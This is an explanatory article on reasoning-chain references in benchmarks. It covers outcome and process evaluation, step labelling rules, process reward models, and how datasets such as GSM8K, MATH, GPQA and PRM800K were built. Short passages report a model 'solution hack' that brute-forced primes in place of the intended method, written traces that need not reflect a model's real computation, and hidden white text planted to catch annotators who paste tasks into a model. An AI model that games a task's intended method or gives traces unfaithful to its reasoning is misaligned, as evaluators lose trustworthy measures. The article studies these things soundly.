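# Expert-written reasoning chains as benchmark references, and how far they scale against model-generated data

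## What a gold-standard reasoning chain is

A gold-standard reasoning chain, or reference chain, is a step-by-step solution that researchers store alongside a test problem and treat as correct. They use it to judge how a language model reaches an answer as well as whether the answer is right. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing models, include only a reference answer for each problem, such as a number or the letter of a multiple-choice option. A smaller number also include reasoning that people wrote or checked.

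Current models usually write out their working before they answer. The survey *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) distinguishes the query (everything the model receives), the trace (the written steps) and the answer. A step has no fixed size. Some researchers split a trace at sentences or blank lines, while others ask a model to split it.

Writing out the working also helps the model. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue that a model performs only a fixed amount of computation for each piece of text it produces, so when a problem needs a search of unknown length, the model must write down partial results and build on them.

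### Right answers from wrong steps

Outcome evaluation scores only the final answer, while process evaluation also scores the steps. Outcome evaluation takes far less effort, since a computer can compare two numbers, but a single fraction is enough to show the problem with relying on it.

Suppose a pupil reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out both 6s. The answer is correct, but the method is wrong because on 26/64 it gives 2/4 instead of 13/32. Leaving aside cancelled zeros, the trick works on only four fractions below 1 with a two-digit numerator and denominator (16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98). A pupil tested on only those four would get full marks under outcome evaluation.

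Models can also be right for other bad reasons. Nwadike and colleagues point to recall. One widely used benchmark asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof, and a model that has seen the definition can pick "appeal to ignorance" without reasoning. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) add lucky guesses and errors that cancel out.

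Process evaluation is limited to judging the written argument. Yeadon and colleagues note that a trace need not reflect the computation that produced the answer. A sound trace therefore shows that the model can write a sound argument, but not how it reached its answer.

### One problem in three forms

One problem is enough to compare the three main ways experts record reasoning. A library owns 64 books, of which 16 are on loan and the rest are on the shelves. What fraction of the books is on the shelves, in lowest terms? The reference answer is 3/4.

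The simplest record is a rationale, a solution in free prose:

> Of the 64 books, 16 are out. Both numbers divide by 16, so a quarter of the books are out, and 1 − 1/4 = 3/4 of them are on the shelves.

People can read a rationale easily, and a model can learn to imitate it. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) used written solutions as training text and also gave them to the annotators who marked mistakes in the model's attempts. A rationale works badly as a template for automatic marking, though. Another solver might count 48 books on the shelves and reduce 48/64, which is just as sound but shares hardly a line with the text above. A program that counts shared words would mark that solver down. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and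 colleagues (2025) note more generally that word overlap fails to capture logical soundness.

A derivation shows what each step follows from. The library problem has three premises: (1) the library owns 64 books, (2) 16 of the books are on loan, and (3) every book not on loan is on the shelves.

| Step | Follows from | Conclusion | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 1, 2 | 16/64 of the books are on loan. | definition of a fraction |
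| D2 | D1 | 1/4 of the books are on loan. | divide both terms by 16 |
| D3 | D2, 3 | 3/4 of the books are on the shelves. | subtract from the whole |

In *P-FOLIO*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2024) collected logic proofs in this format. Their annotators could cite only one or two premises per step and had to name the inference rule. In *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees*, Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues (2021) had already built similar trees for school science, which run from known facts through intermediate conclusions to the answer.

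The citations let a checker test each step separately. Mukherjee and colleagues define a step's premises as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify the step, but not if any member is removed. A checker can therefore test D3 using only D2 and premise 3. If the steps can be translated into formal logic, a program can run the test. Ansari and Liza (2026) did this for P-FOLIO in *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References*, using a logic solver to look for any case where the cited premises are true and the conclusion is false.

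A derivation's weakness is that it records only one route to the conclusion. Yu and colleagues had one annotator write one proof for each problem, although annotators in their pilot had sometimes proved the same conclusion differently. To score a model, they sampled several of its proofs and counted a success if any of them followed the human one. Dalvi and colleagues accepted only the stored tree and reorderings of it, and for their hardest task they removed similar sentences from the supply of facts so that a model could not easily build an alternative tree. Without such precautions, a model that finds a sound route the annotator never considered will appear to fail.

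With step labels, a model writes the solution and a person gives a verdict on each step:

| Step | The model's solution | The expert's label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fraction on loan is 16/64. | correct |
| 2 | Cancelling the 6s gives 1/4. | incorrect (first error) |
| 3 | 1 − 1/4 = 3/4, so 3/4 of the books are on the shelves. | varies with the labelling rules |

This trace would pass outcome evaluation, but its first error is at step 2. Yeadon and colleagues define the first error as the earliest step that asserts something false about the question, the science or mathematics involved, or what the trace has already done. Step 2 meets this definition because the reason it gives is false, even though 16/64 does equal 1/4. An annotator who looked only for false results could miss the error.

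Step 3 is hard to label for a different reason, because its arithmetic is correct but it depends on an incorrect step. Mukherjee and colleagues classify such steps separately, as accumulation errors. Other researchers stop labelling at the first error, or mark every step that depends on it as wrong.

Step labels apply only to one trace, so researchers cannot use them to score the next model's attempt at the library problem, which will consist of different steps. They use the labels to test whether an automatic marker finds the errors that experts found, or to train such a marker.

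Labels on separate steps can also miss an objection to the whole plan. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, describe a problem that asks for the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried the primes nearby until a product matched. Ren and colleagues count this as a "solution hack", because the search replaced the number theory that the question was meant to test. Others could reasonably disagree, since a whole number has only one prime factorisation and the match therefore proves the answer. Marking each step "correct" or "incorrect" doesn't capture this disagreement, which is about the purpose of the problem.

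### What makes a step good

Annotators need a standard before they can label reasoning chains, and research groups have described that standard in many overlapping terms. Lee and Hockenmaier sort these terms into four criteria.

Groundedness means that a step agrees with the information in the query, so a trace that starts from 46 books fails this criterion. The published version of the survey renames it factuality. Validity means that a step contains no errors. In mathematics the calculation must be correct, and in logic the conclusion must follow from what came before. Cancelling the 6s is invalid. Coherence means that the earlier steps supply what the current step needs, so "now subtract 16 from 48" is incoherent if nothing before it produced the 48. Utility means that a step helps to reach the correct answer. The remark that 64 is a power of two is true but doesn't help to solve the library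 problem.

A step can meet one criterion and fail another. Cancelling the 6s has utility because it leads straight to the right result, but it is not valid. One common way to estimate a step's utility is the probability of reaching the correct answer from that step. This estimate requires a reference answer but no expert, so it is easy to produce in bulk. However, it would be high for cancelling the 6s.

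Coherence is the most subjective of the four. Lee and Hockenmaier give the example of the statement that a part of something is present in that thing. One group of annotators considered this a necessary step, while another did not.

### Judges and process reward models

A judge, also called a verifier, critic or monitor, is a model or program that decides whether a trace is sound. It is often a general-purpose language model instructed to look for mistakes. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish three tasks for a judge: assessing the whole trace, locating the first error, and assessing one step given the steps before it.

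Researchers train a process reward model on step labels to score each step of a new trace. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues treated each score as the probability that the step is correct and multiplied the scores to rate the whole trace. If the three steps of the library trace scored 0.98, 0.05 and 0.90, the whole trace would score about 0.04, and almost any sound solution would rank above it.

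The alternative is to train the scoring model on final answers alone. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) did this in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, and acknowledged that some solutions with flawed reasoning then count as correct examples. The library trace would also count as correct, despite its flawed reasoning.

### Measuring models and training them

Researchers use expert records to evaluate and train models. To evaluate a model, they compare its output with the record and report a score. To train one, they adjust it so that its output becomes more like the record or scores higher with a judge trained on the record. They try to keep the evaluation problems separate from the training problems, because a model may reproduce a memorized solution to a problem it has trained on.

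An error usually does less harm in training, because a model learns from many examples and the correct ones can outweigh the wrong ones. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled images of handwritten digits for every correctly labelled one, and their model still recognised more than 90% of new digits. Training with this much noise required a larger training set.

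Models are similarly tolerant of errors in reasoning traces. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations* (2025), models learned well from traces with altered numbers and wrong final answers, but badly from traces whose steps the researchers had shuffled, deleted or padded. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), models trained only on incorrect traces reached 97.7% of the performance of models trained on correct ones. In both experiments, the models were learning to write out long reasoning. Neither experiment covers training on step labels, where the model learns only from the verdict on each step, so these results don't show that label errors are harmless.

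When a benchmark is used for measurement, every faulty item distorts the score directly. Suppose 5 of its 100 reference answers are wrong. A model that can solve 40 of the problems loses about two points. A perfect model loses five, and all of its apparent failures are errors in the benchmark. The distortion therefore grows as models improve. According to a note in *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026), the research group Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems in FrontierMath, its collection of very hard mathematics problems.

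Errors in a benchmark's answers affect models' scores more than their rankings. In *From Small to Large* (2026), one model audited the answers to 612 medical questions and another defended them, which left 125 answers in doubt. When those questions were removed, all twelve tested models gained two to three points, and their order changed only for one pair that had been tied. An older study of images, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), found that removing mislabelled images left one ranking of 34 models unchanged, but that the models' order on the mislabelled images changed drastically once the labels were corrected.

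Reference chains are more prone to error than reference answers, since any step can be wrong. Ansari and Liza warn that when a model disagrees with a human-written chain, the chain may be wrong. The physicists in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) therefore checked the problem and its reference solution before asking whether the model or the automatic grader had made the mistake.

### From rationales to marked proofs

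The first crowd-written rationales for algebra problems came from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017). The researchers gathered 34,202 exam-style questions and paid crowd workers to write about 70,000 more, each with an explanation of the answer. They wanted the explanations for training because, without them, their system had too many possible calculations to search through and failed to learn the task. Cobbe and colleagues later complained that quality control was poor, and in 2021 they released GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with written solutions. Dalvi and colleagues published their entailment trees the same year.

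Researchers then turned from solutions written by people to solutions written by models. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues asked annotators to mark the first major mistake in a model's solution, and in 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, which has about 800,000 labels for individual steps.

By 2025 models were writing full proofs for olympiad problems, and many of these problems have no short answer to check against a reference. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), Pandit, Xu and colleagues had experts label every step of such proofs, and *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) introduced a benchmark for grading proofs. In 2026 this work extended to university mathematics and research-level physics. For *QEDBENCH* (2026), expert judges scored models' proofs from 0 to 1, with 0.9 as the pass mark. Yeadon and colleagues collected 237 physics solutions from three frontier models and labelled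 the final answer and the first false step of each.

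## Commissioning and writing the solutions

A team commissioning reference chains needs problems, people who can solve them, instructions for those people, and other people to check the solutions. Careful teams also run a pilot before the main writing starts. Early choices constrain later ones. For example, a team that takes its problems from old exams gets the solutions with them and needs editors more than writers, whereas a team that wants new questions in graduate physics needs physicists to write them and other physicists to check them.

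### Problems that come with solutions

Old competitions are the cheapest source, because somebody has already solved the problems. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a full worked solution. Of these, 7,500 are for training and 5,000 for testing. Much of the preparation was formatting. The team wrote figures as drawing code so that a text-only model could process them, and put every final answer in a marked box. They also set a standard form for each kind of answer, such as a simplified fraction for a probability, so that a program could compare answers.

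The team then gave 20 of the test problems to six university students. Scores ranged from 8, for a student who does not like mathematics, to 18, for a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad who missed two problems because of arithmetic errors. This is mild evidence that the reference answers are correct, since a very strong solver disputed none of them, but 20 problems is a tiny sample.

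*HARP* (Yue, Madaan and colleagues, 2024) takes its solutions from a wiki run by Art of Problem Solving, a company that teaches competition mathematics, where users post their own solutions to contest problems. The team used a program to copy 6,574 pages covering contests from 1950 to 2024, and kept 5,409 problems after cleaning. They removed usernames, links, and phrases such as "as above" that referred to a different solution on the same page. Where a page held several solutions, a program compared their final answers and discarded the problem if any disagreed. One team member, who had a perfect score in one of these contests at school, then labelled every problem by subject and corrected conversion errors. In the same pass, the team found 313 problems that make no sense without their multiple-choice options.

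Anyone can read these solutions, including the companies that collect training text. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that a model from the Qwen2.5 family, given only the first 60% of each question in a 500-problem sample of MATH, reconstructed the rest of more than half of them. Given only 40% of each question, it still completed 39.2% of them. The missing numbers of a contest problem can't be deduced from its opening, so the model's training data almost certainly included the text. The experiment tested recall of questions, not solutions, but the two often appear on the same web page. Yue and colleagues saw a related sign in Llama models, which did slightly better on the hardest problems than on easier ones and often "switched" to the right answer with no justification. They suspected that the training text contained those problems but could not inspect it.

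Leaking a full reasoning chain does more damage than leaking only the answer, because process evaluation is supposed to catch a model that knows the answer but cannot derive it, and a model that has memorised the published derivation passes that test too. Newly written problems avoid this only until they are published, which is presumably why Scale AI kept its GSM1k set private. According to Yue and colleagues, Scale AI wrote GSM1k under guidelines similar to those for GSM8K.

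Harvesting can also create legal problems. Yue and colleagues noted that MATH seemed to come from Alcumus, Art of Problem Solving's teaching platform. In January 2025 the company sent a takedown notice stating that MATH appeared to have been taken entirely from Alcumus without permission (Art of Problem Solving, 2025). The host disabled access, and Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Mathematics Aptitude Test of Heuristics (MATH) dataset* now opens with the notice.

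University courses offer a middle way. *Classroom Final Exam* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contains 449 problems from homework and exams that instructors had posted online, with the instructors' own solutions. Six instructors expressly approved the release of their material and verified it. Gao and colleagues argue that years of teaching and grading remove the mistakes and ambiguities that newly written questions still contain. This is plausible, but they also recruited 17 reviewers with at least a master's degree to check the problems again. The sources are public web pages, so the risk of leakage remains.

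### Finding people who can write

A careful adult can write solutions to school arithmetic problems, but graduate science requires experts. *SuperGPQA* (2025), a set of 26,529 multiple-choice questions in 285 disciplines, defines an expert as someone who has a PhD or is working towards one. The definition comes from GPQA, an earlier and much smaller science benchmark.

The team learned by trial which parts of the job needed experts. At first it let undergraduates and master's students from leading Chinese universities look for source material. Experts judged the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the team had wasted a significant part of its early budget. After that, only experts chose the sources, and the students translated the questions and turned them into multiple-choice form. The students were also poor at judging whether a generated wrong option was suitable. It seems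 they lacked judgement about the field, and that careful work could not make up for it.

A degree does not guarantee good solutions, so teams also test candidates' work. For *Evaluating the Rationale Understanding of Critical Reasoning in Logical Reading Comprehension* (2023), crowd workers first answered logic questions about short texts, which identified the careful readers. They then wrote trial rationales, which the researchers graded by hand, and 57 workers qualified. For *Xpertbench* (2026), which covers professional tasks, at least one senior specialist reviewed each candidate's trial work and returned or rejected it if it fell short. The team dropped people whose work stayed weak or uneven. Checking can also continue after the work begins. For *OMIBench* (2026), a set of olympiad problems with several images each, every problem went through at least one independent audit, and the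 team used the findings to revise the guidelines and retrain annotators.

A handful of writers can learn a demanding format and apply it consistently, but a small pool also lets models pick up the habits of individual writers, as Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021) warn in *Teach Me to Explain*, a review of 65 datasets of human explanations. In e-SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs, the average worker wrote 860 explanations. They recommend using many writers and checking that nobody has produced too large a share. This advice suits crowd work better than specialist work, where a team may struggle to find three qualified people.

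### Instructions and the pilot

Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend running a pilot before fixing the form of an explanation, to see how people explain the task without a prescribed format. E-SNLI, for example, asked workers to explain why one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To avoid formulaic answers, the organisers drew up a list of 56 templates to filter out. After filtering and rewriting, the explanations still largely followed 28 templates, such as "X is another form of Y". Wiegreffe and Marasović conclude that this structure was natural to the task, and that teams should build such a structure into the instructions when a pilot finds one. They also ask teams to publish the instructions word for word, because small differences in wording change what people write.

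A pilot can also test the instructions. *Guidelines for the Annotation and Visualization of Legal Argumentation Structures* (2026), which covers Chinese court decisions, describes how to do this. Annotators learn the definitions and go through the rules clause by clause, with good and bad examples where available and known ambiguous cases. They read the guidelines on their own and confirm that they have understood them. Several annotators then mark up the same documents independently. The organisers use this round to find rules that people apply differently, and do not expect to keep the data. They revise the guidelines and repeat the round until disagreement falls to an acceptable level.

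Easy pilot items produce agreement that won't last. *Thomson* (2026), a guide to training models for specialist fields, recommends a varied batch with many borderline cases. It also recommends that experts work alone before any discussion, so that the first round records what each of them thinks. If two experts cannot settle a disagreement, a neutral third expert decides, so that the more persistent arguer doesn't win by default.

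### GSM8K: write a problem, then have a stranger solve it

For GSM8K, Cobbe and colleagues ruled out scraping as error-prone and paid people to write everything. They hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, for the first thousand problems, then worked with Surge AI, a data-labelling company, on the rest. The set has 8,500 problems, including 1,000 for testing, and each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic.

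Writers received short instructions to explain their work as fully as possible, in their own style, and not to reuse a setting or template from another problem. To help them start, the team supplied questions generated by GPT-3, which they could use unchanged, alter or ignore. The team then measured how similar each pair of problems was and used the scores to give writers feedback. This was meant to prevent near-copies like those in an earlier algebra dataset, from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*. Its workers had to write a question similar to one they had seen, and some only changed the numbers.

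One GSM8K solution shows the typical level of detail. In the problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them among 16 people. The first line of the solution multiplies 4 by 2 to get 8 dozen, the second converts this to 96 cookies, and the third divides by 16 to get 6 each. Each line contains one calculation, with a description in words of what the result stands for.

Once the set was complete, workers solved every problem again, and nobody got a problem they had written. If the new answer differed from the stored one, the team repaired or discarded the problem. The team then repeated the check on a smaller subset, and answers still disagreed on 1.7% of problems. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that this is the share with serious errors or ambiguities, which would be roughly 145 problems across the whole set. They add that subtler errors could be more common.

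The 1.7% covers only errors in the answers and the wording of the questions, because the check compared only final answers. A solution with a muddled explanation, or with two errors that cancel, would pass as long as the second worker reached the same number. For arithmetic this short, the error rate for the written solutions is probably not much higher. The gap grows with the length of the solution, so a team that used the same check on olympiad problems would learn much less about its reference chains.

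### EntailmentBank: build a tree from facts

Dalvi and colleagues wanted each reasoning step recorded with the facts that support it. They took 1,840 multiple-choice questions from a set of school science exams and asked three trained annotators, graduate and undergraduate students, to build a tree for each, ending in a sentence that combines the question and its answer. A typical step could use the facts that light reflects when it hits a reflective object and that a mirror is a reflective object to conclude that light reflects when it hits a mirror.

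The training covered five rules. Each conclusion must be something a person would typically infer from the facts directly beneath it. Each step must make one inference, such as applying one rule or joining two facts. The tree must include all the knowledge a young child would need to answer the question. Complex conclusions must build on simpler ones, and the final conclusion must answer the question.

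Writing such a tree from scratch would be slow, so the team built a web tool. Two trained models score every sentence in a store of science and general knowledge against the question, and the tool shows the annotator the highest-scoring ones in ranked order. The annotator sorts the useful facts on a worksheet, under headings such as "core facts" and "grounding facts", and then drags them into the tree. Annotators usually start with the facts at the bottom and work up towards the answer, writing the conclusion that each group of facts supports. If the store lacks a fact, the annotator types it in. A second annotator reviews the individual steps and suggests edits.

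The trees contain 5,881 steps, about 3.2 per tree. Half the trees have only one or two steps, and the longest has 17. The review covers the reasoning itself, which the GSM8K check did not. But the reviewer already knows the answer and may accept a poorly justified step because the conclusion is true. Dalvi and colleagues give no figure comparable to the 1.7%, so the two methods can't be compared on accuracy.

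### GPQA: specialists answer each other's questions

GPQA's questions are too specialized for a general reader to check. Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote 448 questions, each with four options and an explanation of the answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), which uses the benchmark, reports the validation results. Two other specialists, who had or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field, answered each question independently. Skilled people from outside the field then answered the questions for comparison. They could search the web freely and spent more than 30 minutes per question on average.

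The specialists were right 65% of the time, or 74% after discounting mistakes they recognised in retrospect. The non-specialists scored 34%, nine points above guessing. So the questions require expertise that a search engine does not easily replace.

The 65% is harder to interpret as a check on the references. If two adults disagree about Beth's cookies, the problem is probably faulty, but when a chemist's answer differs from the question writer's, the question may be wrong, or the chemist may have made a mistake or work in a different area of chemistry. Re-solving therefore becomes less informative just as problems become hard enough to need specialist writers.

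One response is to filter the questions, as GPQA Diamond does. This subset, which many model developers report, contains only the 198 questions that both specialists answered correctly and most outsiders got wrong. The selection should raise the quality of the reference answers, though it probably also discarded some sound but very hard questions. A model's score on Diamond is not comparable with the specialists' 65%, because the selection removed every question that either specialist got wrong.

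### How much to write down

EntailmentBank requires one inference per step, so a reviewer can check whether each conclusion follows without keeping the rest of the chain in mind. But the automatic comparison accepts only the stored tree. If that tree combines three facts in one step, a model that combines two of them first and then adds the third gets no credit for its steps. When Dalvi and colleagues rated 50 of their model's trees by hand, they accepted 58% as correct, compared with about 35% under automatic matching. Any fixed step size will cause such mismatches if the scoring program requires an exact match, and smaller steps give a model more places to differ.

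*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* includes a problem about two trains that reduces to the equation (27x + 17y)/(x + y) = 23, where x and y are the speeds. The stored rationale multiplies out to get 27x + 17y = 23x + 23y, collects terms to get 4x = 6y, and concludes that x/y = 3/2. An equation solver could go straight from the first equation to the ratio, but the researchers included the intermediate steps because they wanted a model that could explain how it reached the ratio.

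Solutions written for competitors skip more steps. One problem in MATH asks for the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when a > b > 0 and ab = 8. The stored solution begins by rewriting the numerator as a² + b² − 2ab + 16, without mentioning that 2ab = 16, which justifies the change. A contest entrant will see this at once, but a program that accepts only stated premises can't get past this step. Neither Hendrycks and colleagues nor the original writer made a mistake, since the solution suits the competitors it was written for.

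It therefore helps to decide who the reader is before debating step size. Dalvi and colleagues named a young child as the reader, and Cobbe and colleagues asked for as much description as possible. University instructors write for students who have attended the lectures, which may partly explain why Gao and colleagues found that models' solutions usually have more steps than instructors'. They interpret the difference as inefficiency in the models, which is also possible.

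Gao and colleagues also show that a team can postpone the decision. They left the instructors' solutions unchanged and later broke each one into a sequence of smaller questions. Their reviewers then confirmed that each sequence was correct. Subdividing a solution later requires someone with the right background to fill in what the writer left out.

The remaining choice is whether to record one solution or several. Another problem in MATH asks how many three-digit numbers of the form ab5 are divisible by 3. The stored solution lists the possible values of a + b (1, 4, 7, 10, 13 and 16), counts the pairs for each, and adds 1 + 4 + 7 + 9 + 6 + 3 to get 30. The model's shorter solution used the fact that the two-digit number ab must leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, as a third of the 90 two-digit numbers do. Both solutions are correct, but they share almost no steps. Wiegreffe and Marasović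 recommend collecting several explanations wherever people explain a task differently.

Harvested data can supply several solutions per problem at no extra cost. The problems in HARP have 2.14 on average, and one from a 2019 contest for younger pupils has 14. *Assessing the Creativity of LLMs in Proposing Novel Solutions to Mathematical Problems* (2024) uses 14,223 solutions to 6,469 problems from the same company's site. It reports fewer solutions for the easiest contests, where few methods exist, and for the olympiads, where few people succeed. Alternative solutions are therefore scarce for the hardest problems, where a marker would most need them. A team that commissions solutions must pay for each one, which helps to explain why HARP has alternative solutions and EntailmentBank has only one tree per question.

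Having several solutions to a problem also allows the consistency check that Yue and colleagues ran on HARP. This check is weaker than GSM8K's because a person who adds a second solution to a wiki page can see the answer to the first.

### How writers go wrong

Leaving out a premise is the most natural mistake, because writers don't notice what they take for granted. EntailmentBank's rule about the young child is one defence. The researchers on logical reading comprehension used another. They collected 4,800 rationales, one for each option of 1,200 questions, then showed a second worker a question, its four options and one of the rationales, and asked which option the rationale supported. A rationale that left out too much would fit more than one option, so the second worker would struggle to match it. The test catches vague rationales, but a specific rationale can pass even if it is false.

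Some writers work backwards from the answer. According to Gao and colleagues, the rationales in many benchmarks justify an answer after the fact and don't show how anyone would find it. Multiple-choice questions encourage this. One algebra question from *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* asks which of five functions satisfies p(a) − p(b) = p(a − b) for all a and b. The rationale tests x², which fails, then x/2, which works, and stops. This is a legitimate exam method, but it is nearly useless as a reference chain because it doesn't explain why x/2 works. A model that explained that the condition holds for any constant multiple of x would give a better solution than the reference.

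The danger is greater when the writer would not have chosen that answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović point out that annotators often have to explain a label someone else assigned, and that an annotator who doubts the label can offer only a hypothesis or a guess. They prefer that the same person choose and explain the answer. Where that is impossible, they suggest asking the writer whether the given answer seems right. GSM8K's design avoided the problem because its writers solved problems they had written themselves and had no official answer to aim at.

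In the *OMIBench* procedure, by contrast, a model receives the reference and writes up to 16 candidate solutions, a filter keeps those with the correct final answer, and reviewers check the ones that remain. Wiegreffe and Marasović favour editing over writing from scratch, since it can improve quality and reduce the quirks of individual writers. But the *OMIBench* reviewers start from text that was produced to fit a known answer and selected for reaching it. Because the filter checks only the final answer, the reviewers have to catch steps that sound right but are wrong.

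Writers under time pressure also reuse text. In CoS-E, a set of crowd-written explanations for common-sense questions, "rivers flow trough valleys" [sic] is the explanation for 529 different questions. Wiegreffe and Marasović think a single worker was probably responsible. An appendix to *STaR* (2022) gives other examples from the same set, including one that reads, in full, "The only answer that makes sense". A search for duplicates finds repeated explanations, but somebody has to read the explanations to find empty ones like this.

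Copying from the web is harder to detect because each copy looks like competent work. The algebra team prohibited it and caught some copiers by comparing every problem with its nearest neighbours in the collection. This worked when more than one person copied the same problem from a popular page, but it would have missed someone who copied from an obscure one.

Even honest experts can import errors this way. In the early stages of *SuperGPQA*, some expert annotators checked their reasoning against exercise websites, and the team later spent much time and money correcting answers the sites had got wrong. Several leading models often gave the same wrong answers as the websites, with the same wrong reasoning. Agreement between a reference and several models is thus weaker evidence that an answer is right, because they may all have drawn on the same bad web page. The team therefore treated a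 question as suspicious when the models all chose the same wrong option, and sent it to an expert. It also asked experts for a screenshot of every source, which made later inspection much faster.

Annotators can now use language models to do their work. In the pilot for *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), which asked annotators to choose the better of two research plans, the organisers caught one using a language model. They added warnings to the instructions and told the annotation company to enforce a ban. They also hid white text in the document, which a person would not see but a model would read if the annotator pasted in the whole task. This method misses annotators who retype the question or ask a model only to polish a draft. The temptation is stronger for solution writers, since a model can produce the entire solution. If that happens unnoticed, a benchmark meant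 to compare models with experts is partly comparing models with each other.

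## Marking the errors in a model's solution

An expert can mark a model's solution instead of writing one. For example, in one entry of PRM800K, the step labels that Lightman and colleagues released in 2023, the problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20). Steps 1 and 2 of the model's 16-step solution give a plan to factor both numbers. Step 3 states that 200,000 = 2⁹ × 5⁴, but that product is 320,000. Steps 4 to 14 factor 20! correctly and explain how to compare the two factorisations. Steps 15 and 16 use the wrong factorisation of 200,000, so the final answer is 320,000 instead of 40,000.

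The annotator marked the plan as neutral and step 3 as incorrect, and labelled no later step. An annotator who treats everything after an error as wrong would reject eleven sound steps, while one who checks what each step relies on would reject only steps 3, 15 and 16. All three could be equally careful, so a team has to agree on its rules before labelling starts.

### The rules an annotator needs

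Annotators need a solution divided into steps before they can mark its errors. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, found that splitting at blank lines left some solutions in fragments too short to make a complete point and others in long paragraphs with several inferences each. They removed every line break and asked a language model to insert new ones between logically complete steps. The model altered the text of fewer than 0.5% of solutions, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem by training their model to write one step per line. Longer steps tend to produce a higher share of "incorrect" labels from the same text, because a step with several inferences is wrong if any of them is wrong.

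Models also try approaches and drop them. Yeadon and colleagues don't count an abandoned approach as an error, but they do count a false claim made along the way. For example, correctly applying conservation of energy and then dropping it because it doesn't help is not an error, but misapplying the law is, even if the model drops the idea a line later. When their annotators discussed the pilot, they disagreed about this kind of exploration more than anything else.

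Marking dropped claims strictly can make a trace look worse than its conclusion warrants. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) reports that wrong steps in long traces seldom feed into the final answer. The researchers read 30 unused steps by hand and found that the model had switched to another strategy in 40% of them, noticed and corrected the mistake in 33%, and rejected the assumption behind the step in 10%.

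Benchmarks differ on how to mark the steps that follow an error. School examiners often give credit for later work that follows correctly from an earlier slip ("error carried forward"). Pandit and colleagues forbid this in Hard2Verify, their set of labelled olympiad proofs. If a model writes 1 + 1 = 3 and then adds 5 to get 8, both steps count as incorrect. Zheng and colleagues consider the correctness of such steps debatable and ask only for the first error.

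Neither policy covers a model that goes back and repairs its mistake. *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) gives two rules for this. A step that builds on a mistake is incorrect ("error propagation"), and a step that corrects the mistake or starts a sound new approach is correct ("error cessation"). Steps 4 to 14 of the factoring solution fit neither rule neatly, since they don't use the false line or repair it. An annotator would presumably mark them correct.

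Yang and colleagues also showed that existing process reward models are more likely to reject a solution if it contains a repaired mistake. They collected solutions with correct final answers, some free of errors and some with a mistake that the model later fixed. The best of three process reward models accepted 98% of the error-free solutions and 88% of the repaired ones, while the worst accepted 79% and 27%. Yang and colleagues count these rejections as failures, but an examiner of finished proofs might also reject the repaired solutions, because they contain false steps.

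Teams differ most over claims that are true but unproved. Yeadon and colleagues let a plausible claim stand even if its justification is incomplete. In PRM800K, a step passes only if a reader can easily verify its computations, so a correct result given without working fails. Pandit and colleagues require support for every claim. When a proof cites a theorem, the annotator must confirm that the theorem's conditions hold and that the proof states its consequence correctly. When a second case is supposed to follow "by a similar argument", the annotator must check that it does before passing the step. Pandit and colleagues' standard suits olympiad proofs, where full marks require every step to be justified, but it would fail many physics solutions that a working physicist would accept.

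A missing case is awkward to mark for a different reason, since the error is something the solution leaves out. Suppose a model factors x² + x = 0 into x(x + 1) = 0, notes that it can divide by x if x is not 0, and answers x = −1. Every line before the answer is true, but the solution omits x = 0. The PRM800K instructions place the error at the final answer. Pandit and colleagues do the same when a whole proof skips a case. If the gap is inside an intermediate result, they mark the step that states the result and every step that depends on it.

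The remaining choice is whether annotators should stop at the first error. Lightman and colleagues had them stop there partly to make a fair comparison with training on final answers. Under this rule, both kinds of label show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the step labels add only its location. Stopping also limits the work, because an annotator with no reference answer has to find one mistake anyway to show that a solution is wrong. But the labelled solutions then end at the first error. Zheng and colleagues counted only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test data that they could have used to test whether a judge finds errors.

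### Choosing which solutions to label

Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 labels on 101,599 solutions. They removed the quality-control items and the steps that annotators could not finish, which left about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH. A single model they had fine-tuned from GPT-4 wrote all the solutions.

At first, annotators saw several candidate versions of each step and could write their own if every candidate was wrong. This was slow because many candidates were nearly identical and some solutions kept making reasonable remarks without progressing. That phase produced about 5% of the labels. For the rest, the model wrote whole solutions in advance, and annotators worked through each one until the first incorrect step.

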